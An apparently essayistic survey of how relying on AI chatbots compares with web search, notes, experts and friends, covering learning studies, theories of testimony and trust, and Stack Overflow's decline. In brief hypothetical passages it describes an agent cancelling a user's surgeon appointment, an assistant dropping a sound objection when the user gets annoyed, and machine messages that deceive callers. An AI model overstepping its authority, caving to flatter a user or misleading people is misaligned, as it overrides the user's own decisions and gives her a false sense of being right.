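Comparing AI directly with an older tool is more useful than running separate experiments on each, because the task and the people can be the same. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People learned about a topic from a chatbot or from ordinary web search and then wrote advice about it. In one experiment, about 1,100 people gave advice on planting a vegetable garden. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote shorter advice with fewer references to facts than those who had used web search.

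Melumad and Yun argue that the form of an answer affects how deeply people learn. A chatbot provides a finished summary, whereas a person who searches has to choose pages, read them and combine the information. They expected people to learn less deeply from a chatbot even if both groups saw the same core facts, and their results supported this. Adding links to the chatbot's answers did not solve the problem. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, in an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that provided links, only about one in four clicked on any.

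With this many participants, the difference is hard to dismiss as chance, but its meaning is less certain. The researchers measured learning partly by what participants said they had learned and partly by the advice they wrote. Someone who has just read a neat summary may see little point in writing at length herself, even if she has understood it. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad cautiously says that people who rely on summaries "tend to develop shallower knowledge".

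A smaller study had a similar result. Refractor reports that Matthias Stadler, a professor in Munich, asked 91 students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, half with Google and half with ChatGPT, and then write an explanation without notes. The ChatGPT users found the task very easy, but Stadler said "they gave surprisingly bad answers".

In the best-known comparison, Nataliya Kos'myna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Some used only their own knowledge, some could use Google and others could use ChatGPT. Frankel reports that connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, was highest with no tool, lower with Google and lowest with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also found it harder to quote from their own essays afterwards.

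The study doesn't show that AI harms the brain, though many news outlets took it as evidence of harm. Lower connectivity while someone uses a tool may mean only that the tool is doing some of the work, and Kos'myna accepts that less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean less involvement. People also find it hard to quote sentences they didn't compose, whether a machine or a friend wrote them. The study was small, and the researchers warn that it concerned only essay writing and may not apply to other tasks. It had not been peer reviewed when Refractor published its article in 2026. In a follow-up, people who had first written an essay unaided kept a high level of connectivity when they rewrote it with ChatGPT.

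If the brain measurements are meaningful, they suggest a difference of degree, because the results for Google users fell between those for ChatGPT users and those for people using no tool. Melumad and Yun's explanation also fits a difference of degree, since a search engine leaves more of the choosing and combining to its user than a chatbot does, and books leave even more.

### AI compared with taking notes

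Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, compared AI with notes directly. In 2024, they asked 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England to study two short history texts, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each pupil studied one text with a chatbot. For the other text, one group took notes, and a second group took notes and used the chatbot as well. The pupils had 10 to 15 minutes for each text, and nobody told them there would be a test. Three days later, the researchers tested them on both texts. The table gives the average scores of the 344 pupils whose results they analysed:

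| Test | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the text, out of 20 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension, out of 12 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall, out of 50 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Pupils scored higher with notes than with the chatbot on every measure. When they used both, they scored slightly higher on facts and comprehension than with the chatbot alone, but there was no clear difference in free recall. They spent about a minute longer when they took notes, but time spent did not predict their scores.

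The pupils mostly used the chatbot sensibly. About 90 per cent asked it at least once for more information or a deeper explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. They questioned whether they could trust it in only six of their 4,929 messages. They also misjudged what was helping them. In the first group, 42 per cent preferred the chatbot and 27 per cent preferred notes, and on average the group rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text.

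Kreijkes and colleagues did not include a group that only read the texts, so the chatbot may simply have helped pupils less than notes did, rather than harmed them. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than those of 2026. About half the pupils often took notes for schoolwork, but only about 15 per cent often used AI for it. The tests covered only the set texts, so pupils got no credit for anything else they learned from the chatbot, such as details of Mandela's life.

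A bigger problem with using this result to compare AI with external memory tools is that the researchers tested what pupils remembered three days later, not how well they could look things up in their notes. A notebook is useful for storing information because its owner can consult it later, but these pupils benefited from writing their notes, which meant deciding what mattered and putting it into words. Taking notes this way is almost the opposite of offloading, since it makes a reader do more work on the text.

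The results for pupils who had both tools support this. About a quarter of them copied so heavily that more than 70 per cent of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's text, and about 16 per cent copied almost everything. Kreijkes and colleagues suspect that this copying weakened the benefit of taking notes. These pupils' notes may have been better than what they would have written themselves, but the chatbot had selected and worded the content. So whether a pupil has notes or AI may matter less than whether she has worked out for herself what the text says.

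### The comparison nobody has made

These results are consistent with the idea that people get less practice at whatever a tool does for them. Someone who stores a list remembers less of it, someone who follows satellite navigation may get worse at finding her way, and someone who gets a chatbot to do her fractions does worse on the next ones. The calculator studies show that the loss isn't inevitable, at least for pupils who also practise in class.

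By this rule, AI works the same way as older tools but can take over more. A notebook can't compare two treatments, so a woman who relies on a notebook still has to practise comparing. If she has a chatbot make her comparisons for years, she may lose that ability. In that respect AI would differ in kind from notes, though not from every earlier tool, because satellite navigation also does the route-finding that a person with only a written address still has to do. So far, the evidence that AI weakens reasoning comes mostly from short experiments on school-type problems, in which nobody had to weigh a lost summer of walking against a small risk of complications.

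The studies also don't show that AI damages basic capacities. Liu and colleagues tested fractions and reading, not attention or working memory. Shaw and Nave gave people a short intelligence test, but only once, to see who resisted wrong answers, so it couldn't reveal a decline.

A better experiment would follow people for several months while they learned to make some kind of decision, such as choosing between treatments for imaginary patients. One group would have no aid, a second could keep and consult notes, and a third could ask a chatbot for recommendations. The researchers would then take away the notes and the chatbot and test how much people remembered, how well they judged new cases and how soon they gave up. They would also measure attention and working memory before and after. They should tell some people in each group about the test from the start, because in Grinschgl's experiments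 a warning removed most of the harm that offloading did to memory.

If the people with notes forgot more facts than the people with no aid but judged new cases equally well, while the people with the chatbot judged new cases worse, the two tools would have affected different abilities. If both groups did slightly worse at both tasks, and the chatbot users declined more, the tools' effects would differ in degree.

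The experiment would also need a group that could ask a knowledgeable person. Liu and colleagues contrast AI with a good mentor, who notices when a student keeps coming back for answers and stops supplying them, but they didn't test one. Many human helpers don't stop. If pupils gave up as soon after an older sister had done their fractions for them as they did after using AI, the harm would come from getting the answers too easily, regardless of who or what supplied them.

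## Is asking an AI like asking another person?

People asked parents, priests and doctors to think things through for them long before they could ask machines, so an AI assistant may have more in common with an adviser than with a notebook. When Clark and Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, they also considered other people. In an "unusually interdependent couple", they wrote, one partner's beliefs could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A waiter might likewise hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and a secretary or an accountant might hold other beliefs. Clark and Chalmers required "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility", though perhaps only in one area of life.

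An accountant keeps the receipts his client gave him, but unlike a notebook, he also decides which of them count as business expenses. If the client once noted what each receipt was for, her beliefs about the receipts might be partly in him. But his decision about the expenses fails the fourth of Otto's conditions because it is new to her, just as a chatbot's recommendation is new to its user.

A chatbot is easier to reach than an accountant, and some people rely on one heavily. Whether they trust it is harder to judge, because "trust" can mean confidence that a source is accurate, or an attitude that people take only towards someone who could let them down.

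### Couples who remember for each other

The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s, partly by thinking about couples. Suppose Maya and Tom have lived together for twenty years. Maya looks after the money and keeps track of the relatives, and Tom deals with the car and the children's school. When a letter comes from the school about a trip in May, Maya hands it to Tom and forgets the date, remembering only that he will know it.

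A neighbour later asks Maya when the trip is, and she asks Tom. He recalls it is on the Thursday after her mother's birthday. Maya knows the birthday is on Monday the 11th, so the trip must be on the 14th. Neither could have given the date alone. For this to work, each had to know roughly what the other knew, pass new information to the right person, and ask the right person for it later.

Couples seem to develop these arrangements without planning them. In a 1991 experiment by Wegner and two colleagues, dating couples together remembered more than pairs of strangers when neither group was told how to divide the material. When the experimenters assigned topics to each person, the couples did worse than the strangers, probably because the assignment clashed with the way they already divided things.

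The woman with the worn knee can build half of such a system with an AI assistant by learning what it answers well and no longer trying to remember those things herself. But a chatbot without memory can't learn what she knows, and it will never rely on her to remember the date of a school trip. The assistant that holds her diary does keep track of her, and an agent may ask her for information it needs to finish a task. Even then, the task is hers, and she is the one who loses if it fails, unless the AI turns out to have interests of its own. Maya and Tom, by contrast, each have a reason to keep remembering their share and to notice when the other starts forgetting.

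### Relying on reasons one cannot check

Maya could check the date with the school, but people often can't check what an expert tells them. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

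Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. The woman may have good reasons to believe her surgeon has good reasons to believe her cartilage is worn. Her reasons concern the surgeon, who has trained for years and has seen the scan, and they add nothing to the evidence that her cartilage is worn. She may be unable to read the scan, judge whether the surgeon has read it well, or even follow his explanation. If that made her belief irrational, Hardwig says, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

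He goes further and claims that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't try to settle the matter by reading up on her illness and diagnosing herself. She can ask other experts to help her compare the doctors, which makes her dependence on experts better informed but doesn't end it.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics experiment whose published report had 99 authors. The team measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Nobody had all the evidence, and many authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the group as a whole knew the result.

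If the woman can rationally defer to a surgeon whose reasons she can't understand, then her inability to check an AI assistant's reasoning is not by itself an objection to relying on it, and doesn't distinguish AI from human experts.

But Hardwig also requires that a chain of people relying on each other end with someone who has the evidence, and this is easier to apply to surgeons than to chatbots. When a chatbot reports how long patients took to recover in published trials, the chain may well end with the researchers who ran the trials. When it weighs those trials against her job and her stairs and recommends physiotherapy, it is less clear who looked into the question. One could answer that the system did, and that a good record on similar questions is as sound a reason to defer to it as a surgeon's diploma. But the record would have to cover questions like hers, and exams with agreed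 answers are a poor guide to how well anyone weighs a lost summer against a small risk.

### Answering for what one says

Philosophers call what people say or assert "testimony" when others can learn from it. They disagree about why it gives a listener a reason to believe. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argues that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

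Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words*, explains the difference with an example. If a woman heads for the fridge to fetch another beer, a friend watching her has evidence that there is beer in it. If she tells him there is beer, she also makes herself responsible for being right, and he can complain if there is none. Edward Hinchman similarly holds in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that the listener's entitlement to believe comes from understanding what the speaker is doing, not from evidence that the claim is true.

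Moran supports his view with an argument about planted evidence. If a detective learns that someone left a footprint on purpose to make her believe something, she stops trusting it. Speakers also choose their words to influence beliefs, yet listeners don't normally hold that against them. Moran infers that words must offer something other than evidence. Graham replies that planted evidence is suspect only when the person who planted it may want to mislead, and that people sometimes leave clues to be helpful. He also points out that small children tell adults where their toys are without guaranteeing anything. He accepts that people do give assurances, but doubts that all telling works this way.

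Graham's objections weaken Moran's claim about speech in general, but the woman's friend the nurse probably does give an assurance when she recommends physiotherapy. If the woman's sister asks why she has put off the operation, the woman can say that the nurse advised it, and the sister can question the nurse about it. If the knee gets worse, the nurse will have to explain her advice.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can't "stand behind" its words. They start from the widely held view that a machine can't be morally responsible for what it does. They then follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and behaving accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what follows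 from the words and so can't really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output justifies a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Their conclusion seems too strong for a system with a good record. If a chatbot had been right about a hundred pairs of medicines, the woman would have some reason to believe it about the next pair, even without anyone's assurance. The lack of assurance would matter most if the chatbot was wrong, since nobody would owe her an explanation. A hospital could provide that assurance by adopting the chatbot and taking responsibility for its advice, as it does for its nurses' advice.

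A user also can't always rely on assurances from the people who wrote a language model's training text, because the model can combine many texts into a sentence that none of them wrote or promised anyone was true. Moran thinks that someone who overhears an assurance gets the same reason to believe as the person it was meant for, but for such a sentence there is no assurance to overhear. Graham compares overhearing an assurance with benefiting from speed limits, which give every driver a reason to expect others not to go much too fast, though only the police can fine them. A patient who reads a surgeon's article for other surgeons benefits in the same way, because the surgeon has a reputation to lose.

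### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. Kant's neighbours are said to have used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. A shopper relies on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and may also trust him not to want his customers harmed. People who trust accept that the other person could do harm, but don't expect it.

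*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", though later philosophers often took her to mean that broken trust is always betrayal. A nurse who gives a friend careless advice because she is tired has let the friend down, but she has betrayed the friend if she recommends physiotherapy because she doesn't want to help out after an operation.

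Neither description clearly fits an AI assistant that gives bad advice. It would have to have some good will toward the woman, or at least be capable of it, and whether an AI system has aims or interests of its own is a separate dispute. She might still trust the people who run it, as the shopper trusts the shopkeeper, relying on their wish to keep her as a customer. But they don't know she exists, so their good will can't include concern for her knee.

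In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review why people treat chatbots as they would "a friend or a trusted expert". People are used to fluent language coming from someone with beliefs and feelings, so they may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program. Freire and colleagues compare this with seeing faces in clouds. A user may really feel betrayed by a chatbot, but that doesn't show that the chatbot owed her anything.

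Baier also notes that trust usually leaves the trusted person some discretion, within limits that "normal people" can pick up. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even if he meant well. An agent that cancels the woman's appointment with the surgeon because she has started physiotherapy would make a similar mistake. Designers can give an agent explicit limits, and a good language model can infer many unstated ones. The nurse has the advantage of knowing the woman's situation firsthand. She has climbed the woman's stairs, knows how long the local waiting list is, and may notice that her friend never mentions who would cook after an operation. The assistant has only the information about her situation that the woman types or gives it access to, and she may not think of the cooking.

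This gap could shrink as people give AI systems more of their messages and records. But more information wouldn't by itself mean that the AI shares the situation. The nurse will still be her friend and still live nearby when the consequences arrive.

### How people correct each other

Trusting everyone would be dangerous. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues proposed that people have a set of abilities for avoiding misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. People use some of these abilities to judge the source, such as whether a speaker is competent and means well, and others to judge the content, such as whether a claim fits what they already believe. Sperber and his colleagues think that people could not have kept benefiting from communication without such checks, because liars would have exploited listeners.

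The woman can use both sorts of check on her friend the nurse. She knows that the nurse works on a children's ward and has little to do with knees, and she can hear when the nurse is guessing. A chatbot gives fewer such clues, since its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Guingrich and colleagues say that people tend to see language models as unbiased experts. They also report documented cases in which people were more likely to seek and act on a model's suggestion than another person's, even an expert's. However, they allow that other people may still influence beliefs as much overall, or more.

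Someone who asks a chatbot a question can still check the answer against what she knows. That works badly when she knows little about the subject, which is often why she asked.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning developed mainly to help people convince others and evaluate others' arguments. This would explain why people who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already think. That habit does less damage in a discussion, because each side looks for weaknesses in the other's case.

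A well-known card puzzle shows the benefit of discussing a problem with other people. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Most people who work alone get it wrong. Groups that discuss it do much better, since a member who sees the answer can usually explain it to the rest.

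An AI assistant could be a useful partner in this sort of exchange. It can argue for the operation as readily as for physiotherapy, and the woman may be better at finding faults in its arguments than in her own. But if it drops a sound objection as soon as she shows annoyance, she will feel she has won the argument even though her reasoning hasn't been tested. Friends also give in to avoid conflict, though a friend who expects to help with the consequences has a reason to keep objecting.

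People can also correct each other. If the woman persuades the nurse that an early operation makes sense for someone with her job, the nurse may give the next friend better advice. A chatbot without memory can't use what she said in later conversations unless the company trains it on the exchange.

### Testimony, a reading or a third thing

*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) surveys a dispute about whether machines can give testimony, or whether people who learn from them are only reading an instrument. It opens with the story of an 86-year-old British woman who used to begin her Google searches with "please" and end them with "thank you" because she thought that someone at the company's headquarters handled each search.

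The philosopher Sanford Goldberg makes the best case for treating machine output as an instrument reading rather than testimony. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 38.2 degrees, he alone is responsible for believing it. His belief is only as good as his grounds for relying on the thermometer, such as its past accuracy or what he knows about the manufacturer. The manufacturer may have vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody vouched for this reading. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says it is, she takes responsibility for that claim. Goldberg later accepted that the standards instrument makers follow give users legitimate expectations, but he still held that only a mind's reliable thinking can pass on justification the way testimony does.

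Freiman and Miller respond that human testimony doesn't always come with a personal guarantee of its content. In their example, a police constable wants to know how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out her washing, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. "She's fine" comes back along the same chain. The people in the middle are responsible only for passing the message on accurately, yet the constable learns from what they say. The example fits a loudspeaker or a search engine better than a chatbot, because the paperboy repeats a message that began with someone who knew, while a chatbot may be the first to put the claim together.

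Others think that what machines tell us counts as testimony. Christopher Green argues that a separate category is pointless if a belief from a machine has the same content and standing as one from a person, and the listener used the same abilities and had the same experience in forming it. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Billy Wheeler draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who gives her pupils an accurate account of evolution that she doesn't believe. He argues that if speakers can testify to things they don't believe, a machine's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent it from testifying.

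Freiman and Miller doubt that machines are free of deceit, though a critic could argue that the teacher might have lied and the machine could not. Someone phoning a call centre may hear from a recording that she is third in line when its designers chose the number to keep her waiting patiently. Philip Nickel counts such messages as insincere speech by the machine, though the designers are the ones who intend to deceive.

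Freiman and Miller proposed a third category, "quasi-testimony". A machine's output belongs to it if designers built the machine to produce language that seems enough like human testimony, and if the output meets a standard that resembles or depends on the standards for human testimony. They kept the prefix because machines still didn't joke, followed scripts and couldn't easily change the subject, made different kinds of mistake from people (such as charging 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol), and had no moral worth. They added that the category would need rethinking if machines became able to speak without a script.

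In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) proposes calling a chatbot's output "AI-testimony" if it makes a claim, if no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and if people experience it as similar to a human's. This definition avoids treating the chatbot as a human-like agent. It covers how the output is produced and how people experience it, but leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

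That question has become harder as machines have become more fluent. Somebody at the airport decided what the loudspeaker would announce, so passengers can complain to the airport if the gate is wrong, but nobody at an AI company decided that the woman should try physiotherapy first. Her chatbot is much closer than a loudspeaker to the nurse in the range of things it can discuss, but its individual statements have less human backing than the loudspeaker's. A third category therefore seems best, as long as it isn't taken to mean something halfway between a person and a thermometer.

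### What people may get from an AI and not from a friend

The comparison so far has been with a well-informed nurse who is fond of the woman, but many people have no such friend. Someone who can't get an appointment for months, or doesn't speak the local language well, may have to choose between a chatbot and a relative's guess. In that case, it matters less that the chatbot gives no personal assurance, since the relative's assurance wouldn't be worth much.

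A chatbot will also explain the anaesthetic for the tenth time without getting impatient. The woman can tell it that she has skipped her exercises for a month, which she might hide from the nurse and even from the surgeon, and advice based on the truth is likely to be better. But if nobody minds about the exercises, she loses the prospect of her friend's disapproval, which might have got her to do them.

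Human advisers can also be dishonest. Hardwig lists reasons for refusing to defer to an expert: he may have a stake in the matter, lie, refuse to admit a mistake, cover for colleagues or give in to pressure from others in his field. These faults do more harm to laypeople than to other experts, who can test his arguments. Baier warns that trust invites confidence tricksters and that exploitation, like friendship, thrives on it. A chatbot has no hospital colleagues to protect. It may have other biases, including some that serve the company that runs it, but it could still help the woman notice that her surgeon had avoided a question.

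She could consult all three, using the assistant at night to work out what to ask, putting the questions to the surgeon, and then talking to the nurse about what he said. The surgeon would be accountable for his recommendation, and the nurse might remember the cooking. But people who have a friend to ask may not bother to ask her once they have an assistant. People with nobody else to ask probably gain the most from an AI adviser, but they are also the least able to find out when it is wrong.

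## What happens when people ask an AI instead of each other?

The woman's diary couldn't give her advice, so she still had a reason to phone the nurse. An AI assistant can answer the question she would have asked her friend, and if the answer satisfies her, she may not call. The nurse then doesn't hear how the knee is doing, and a neighbour with the same problem loses the chance to learn from their conversation.

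Other tools replaced conversations before AI did. A driver with a map doesn't need to stop and ask for directions, and programmers who could search the web had less reason to interrupt a colleague. The important questions are how many conversations AI replaces and what people lose without them.

### How far has this gone?

Nobody counts phone calls to friends who are nurses, but programmers have long asked each other for help in public. On the website Stack Overflow, anyone can post a programming question, and other users answer it and vote on the answers. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these figures from the site's public database:

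| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. According to KIberblick, many programmers blame the site's culture, in which users quickly closed questions as duplicates and were harsh with beginners. But the first fall, of 47 per cent, took more than eight years, and the second, of 99 per cent, took less than four. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that during the second fall, the share of programmers in the company's annual survey who said they used AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025.

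In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Any other cause, such as a holiday season, should have reduced posting on all five sites. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the others. The average fall over the six months was 15 per cent, because people took up ChatGPT gradually.

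Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25 per cent as a minimum, since ChatGPT probably drew some questions away from the comparison sites too. Their data end in May 2023, so they can't show how much of the later collapse AI caused. AI probably caused most of it, given the change of pace.

Some of the discussion has moved elsewhere. The programmer Vincent Schmalbach told ITPro, in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, that he used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day. He now usually reads Google's AI summary and, when he does click through to a website, usually goes to GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. People still talk to each other online. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that Reddit, which people use more for socialising, has had no comparable fall.

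Public exchanges on GitHub may be changing as well. In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on the site from 2019 to 2025. Jiang scored how much code each person produced every quarter and how much they took part in public exchanges, such as reviewing other people's code. Programmers used to take part more than usual in quarters when they produced more code than usual. After mid-2022, as AI coding tools spread, this link weakened by about 44 per cent. Among 237 programmers who also answered a survey, the timing of the weakening matched when they said they had started using AI.

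This association doesn't prove that AI was the cause. The link could also weaken without people having fewer conversations, for example if someone used AI to write twice as much code but discussed it as often as before.

Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen said that help from classmates now often came through AI. One student had never used AI herself, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code ChatGPT had written. Another said she sometimes put classmates' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers, and that they thanked her warmly although she felt she had done nothing. Eleven had noticed effects on their community, such as loneliness. One said that class chat groups once full of homework questions had gone quiet.

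Hou and colleagues call these student impressions anecdotal, and had no record of how often the students used to ask each other for help. Still, the interviews describe something that the counts would miss, because a classmate passing on ChatGPT's answer would still be counted as an exchange between two people.

AI could also increase human exchange. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, suggest that it might help people answer a wider range of each other's questions. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found some evidence of this. They grouped Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release and followed them for a year afterward. People who had mostly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more. Their answers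 also became more similar to an OpenAI model's answers to the same questions, which suggests that some of them had help from AI.

Askers accepted a smaller share of the extra answers than of earlier ones. Regular answerers wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. So AI brought some people into the discussion, but someone who posts a question for humans and gets ChatGPT's answer second-hand may not gain much.

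### Answers that nobody else can read

When a programmer asked a question on Stack Overflow, KIberblick explains, someone with the same problem two years later could find the answer, along with objections to it and perhaps a warning that it no longer worked in version 3. When a programmer asks an AI assistant instead, the solution stays in one person's chat history. Within companies, a programmer who solved a strange problem used to write it up for the team. Now five colleagues may ask their assistants the same question and get five slightly different answers.

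A senior Stack Overflow manager, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". That is a fair point about the existing archive, which PPC Land puts at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. PPC Land also notes that a site can keep many readers after people stop posting. But the existing archive can't contain answers to problems that arise next year.

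The loss would matter less if the only questions people had stopped posting were simple ones that the site had already answered many times. Han and colleagues used an AI to sort 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that AI is eroding easy knowledge first, while more complex and less common knowledge persists.

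These are shares of a total that was shrinking fast. If the whole site followed the same pattern, basic questions fell from about 37,000 a month in November 2022 to about 280 in December 2025, and advanced questions fell from about 16,000 to about 2,200. This rough estimate suggests that public discussion of hard problems has also shrunk greatly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise found that experts and novices cut their posting by similar amounts in the first six months, and that votes on posts hardly changed.

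### Could shared knowledge collapse?

AI systems got much of their programming knowledge from public answers like these. If people stop writing new ones because they can ask AI, the AI may eventually have less to learn from. Andrew Peterson has modelled this sort of "knowledge collapse", as have Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026). A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen.

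Suppose a community has 1,000 public answers that work. Every year a fifth of them go out of date because the software changes, and people ask and answer 200 new questions, so the total stays at 1,000. Then an AI system learns all the answers. Asking it is quicker, so people take nine out of ten questions to it, and the community adds only 20 public answers a year. After one year 820 answers still work, after five years about 395, and after ten about 197. The total keeps falling towards 100, where the 20 new answers each year would replace the 20 that go out of date.

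Everyone in this example can be acting sensibly. In the first year, the AI can answer almost any question the community could, and it does so within seconds. Each person who asks it gets the full benefit of that speed, but strangers who would later have read a public answer no longer have one to read.

The example assumes that the AI can learn new solutions only from public answers. If it could work them out from software manuals, or by writing and testing code, it could stay up to date even as the public record shrank. KIberblick calls it an open question whether models can make up for the shortage from documentation and code alone.

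It also assumes that people keep what they learn from AI to themselves. If they tested and published half of the 180 solutions they now get privately each year, the community would gain 110 answers a year and the total would settle at 550. Testing matters because training a model on another model's output is, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, like photocopying a photocopy.

The last assumption is that people keep asking the AI as its answers get worse. If they noticed, they would have a reason to return to each other, and the decline would slow or stop. Han and colleagues' results partly fit this, since topics with little existing material, where AI is probably weaker, gained a larger share of the questions. But people can return only if someone is still there to answer. Kim and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which users leave, and the remaining contributors get less help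 and company in return and lose motivation too. A community might then disappear before anyone noticed that the AI's answers depended on it.

### Beginners who don't meet experts

When a beginner asks an expert for help, they also get to know each other. A fourth-year student who helped run a computing honour society told Hou and colleagues that new students now interacted much less with experienced ones. Another student said conversations with people had taught him things he hadn't meant to ask about. He also valued professors who could connect a problem to other ideas, which he doubted ChatGPT could do.

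Hou and colleagues also worry that new students will miss out on the "hidden curriculum", the unwritten rules and strategies that students need but nobody teaches in class. A student who has never heard of summer internships won't ask an AI how to get one, whereas an older student might mention hers while helping with homework. Hou and colleagues expect this to do the most harm to students whose parents didn't go to university, because they can't learn these things at home.

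An AI assistant could also mention internships if it had been designed to raise such things or the student had told it about his plans, but it couldn't introduce him to the person who did the hiring. Kim and colleagues note that people who answer questions on sites like Stack Overflow also benefit, by improving their own skills and building a reputation. If beginners stop asking, the next generation of experts may get less practice at explaining what they know.

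Jiang's study gives some reason to be less worried. Programmers' public exchanges weakened more when they were for finding information or fixing errors than when they were for making first contact with someone new, so people might be taking routine questions to AI while still forming new relationships. But most of those programmers had been working for years, since Jiang followed the same people from 2019. The students were only beginning to meet people in their field, and beginners often get to know experts by asking them routine questions.

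### When everyone makes the same mistake

Groups are often more accurate than their members because people make different mistakes. Suppose a hundred people estimate how many days off work someone with a desk job needs after a knee operation, and each is typically wrong by about ten days. If their errors are unrelated, the high and low guesses mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only about one day. If they have all consulted the same source, they share part of their error, and averaging can't remove that part.

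Statisticians measure the size of typical errors with the standard deviation, *s*, and its square, the variance. The correlation, *r*, is 0 when people's errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For *n* people, each with the same *s* and with the same *r* between any two of them, the variance of their average is:

*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The first part, *s*²/*n*, shrinks as more people join. The rest comes from the errors they share, and it stays close to *rs*² however many people there are. For a hundred people with a standard deviation of ten days, the results are:

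| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Unrelated guesses that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 days | About 9 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 days | About 3 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 days | Fewer than 2 |
| 1 | 10 days | 1 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, asking a hundred people is about as useful as asking three whose errors are unrelated. Asking a million would hardly help more, because the standard deviation of their average answer would still be about 5.5 days.

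These correlations are only illustrations. The real correlation among people who use the same chatbot would depend on how closely they follow it and how much they already know. People also use different chatbots, and one chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. This variety lowers the correlation only if the answers differ in substance, not just in wording.

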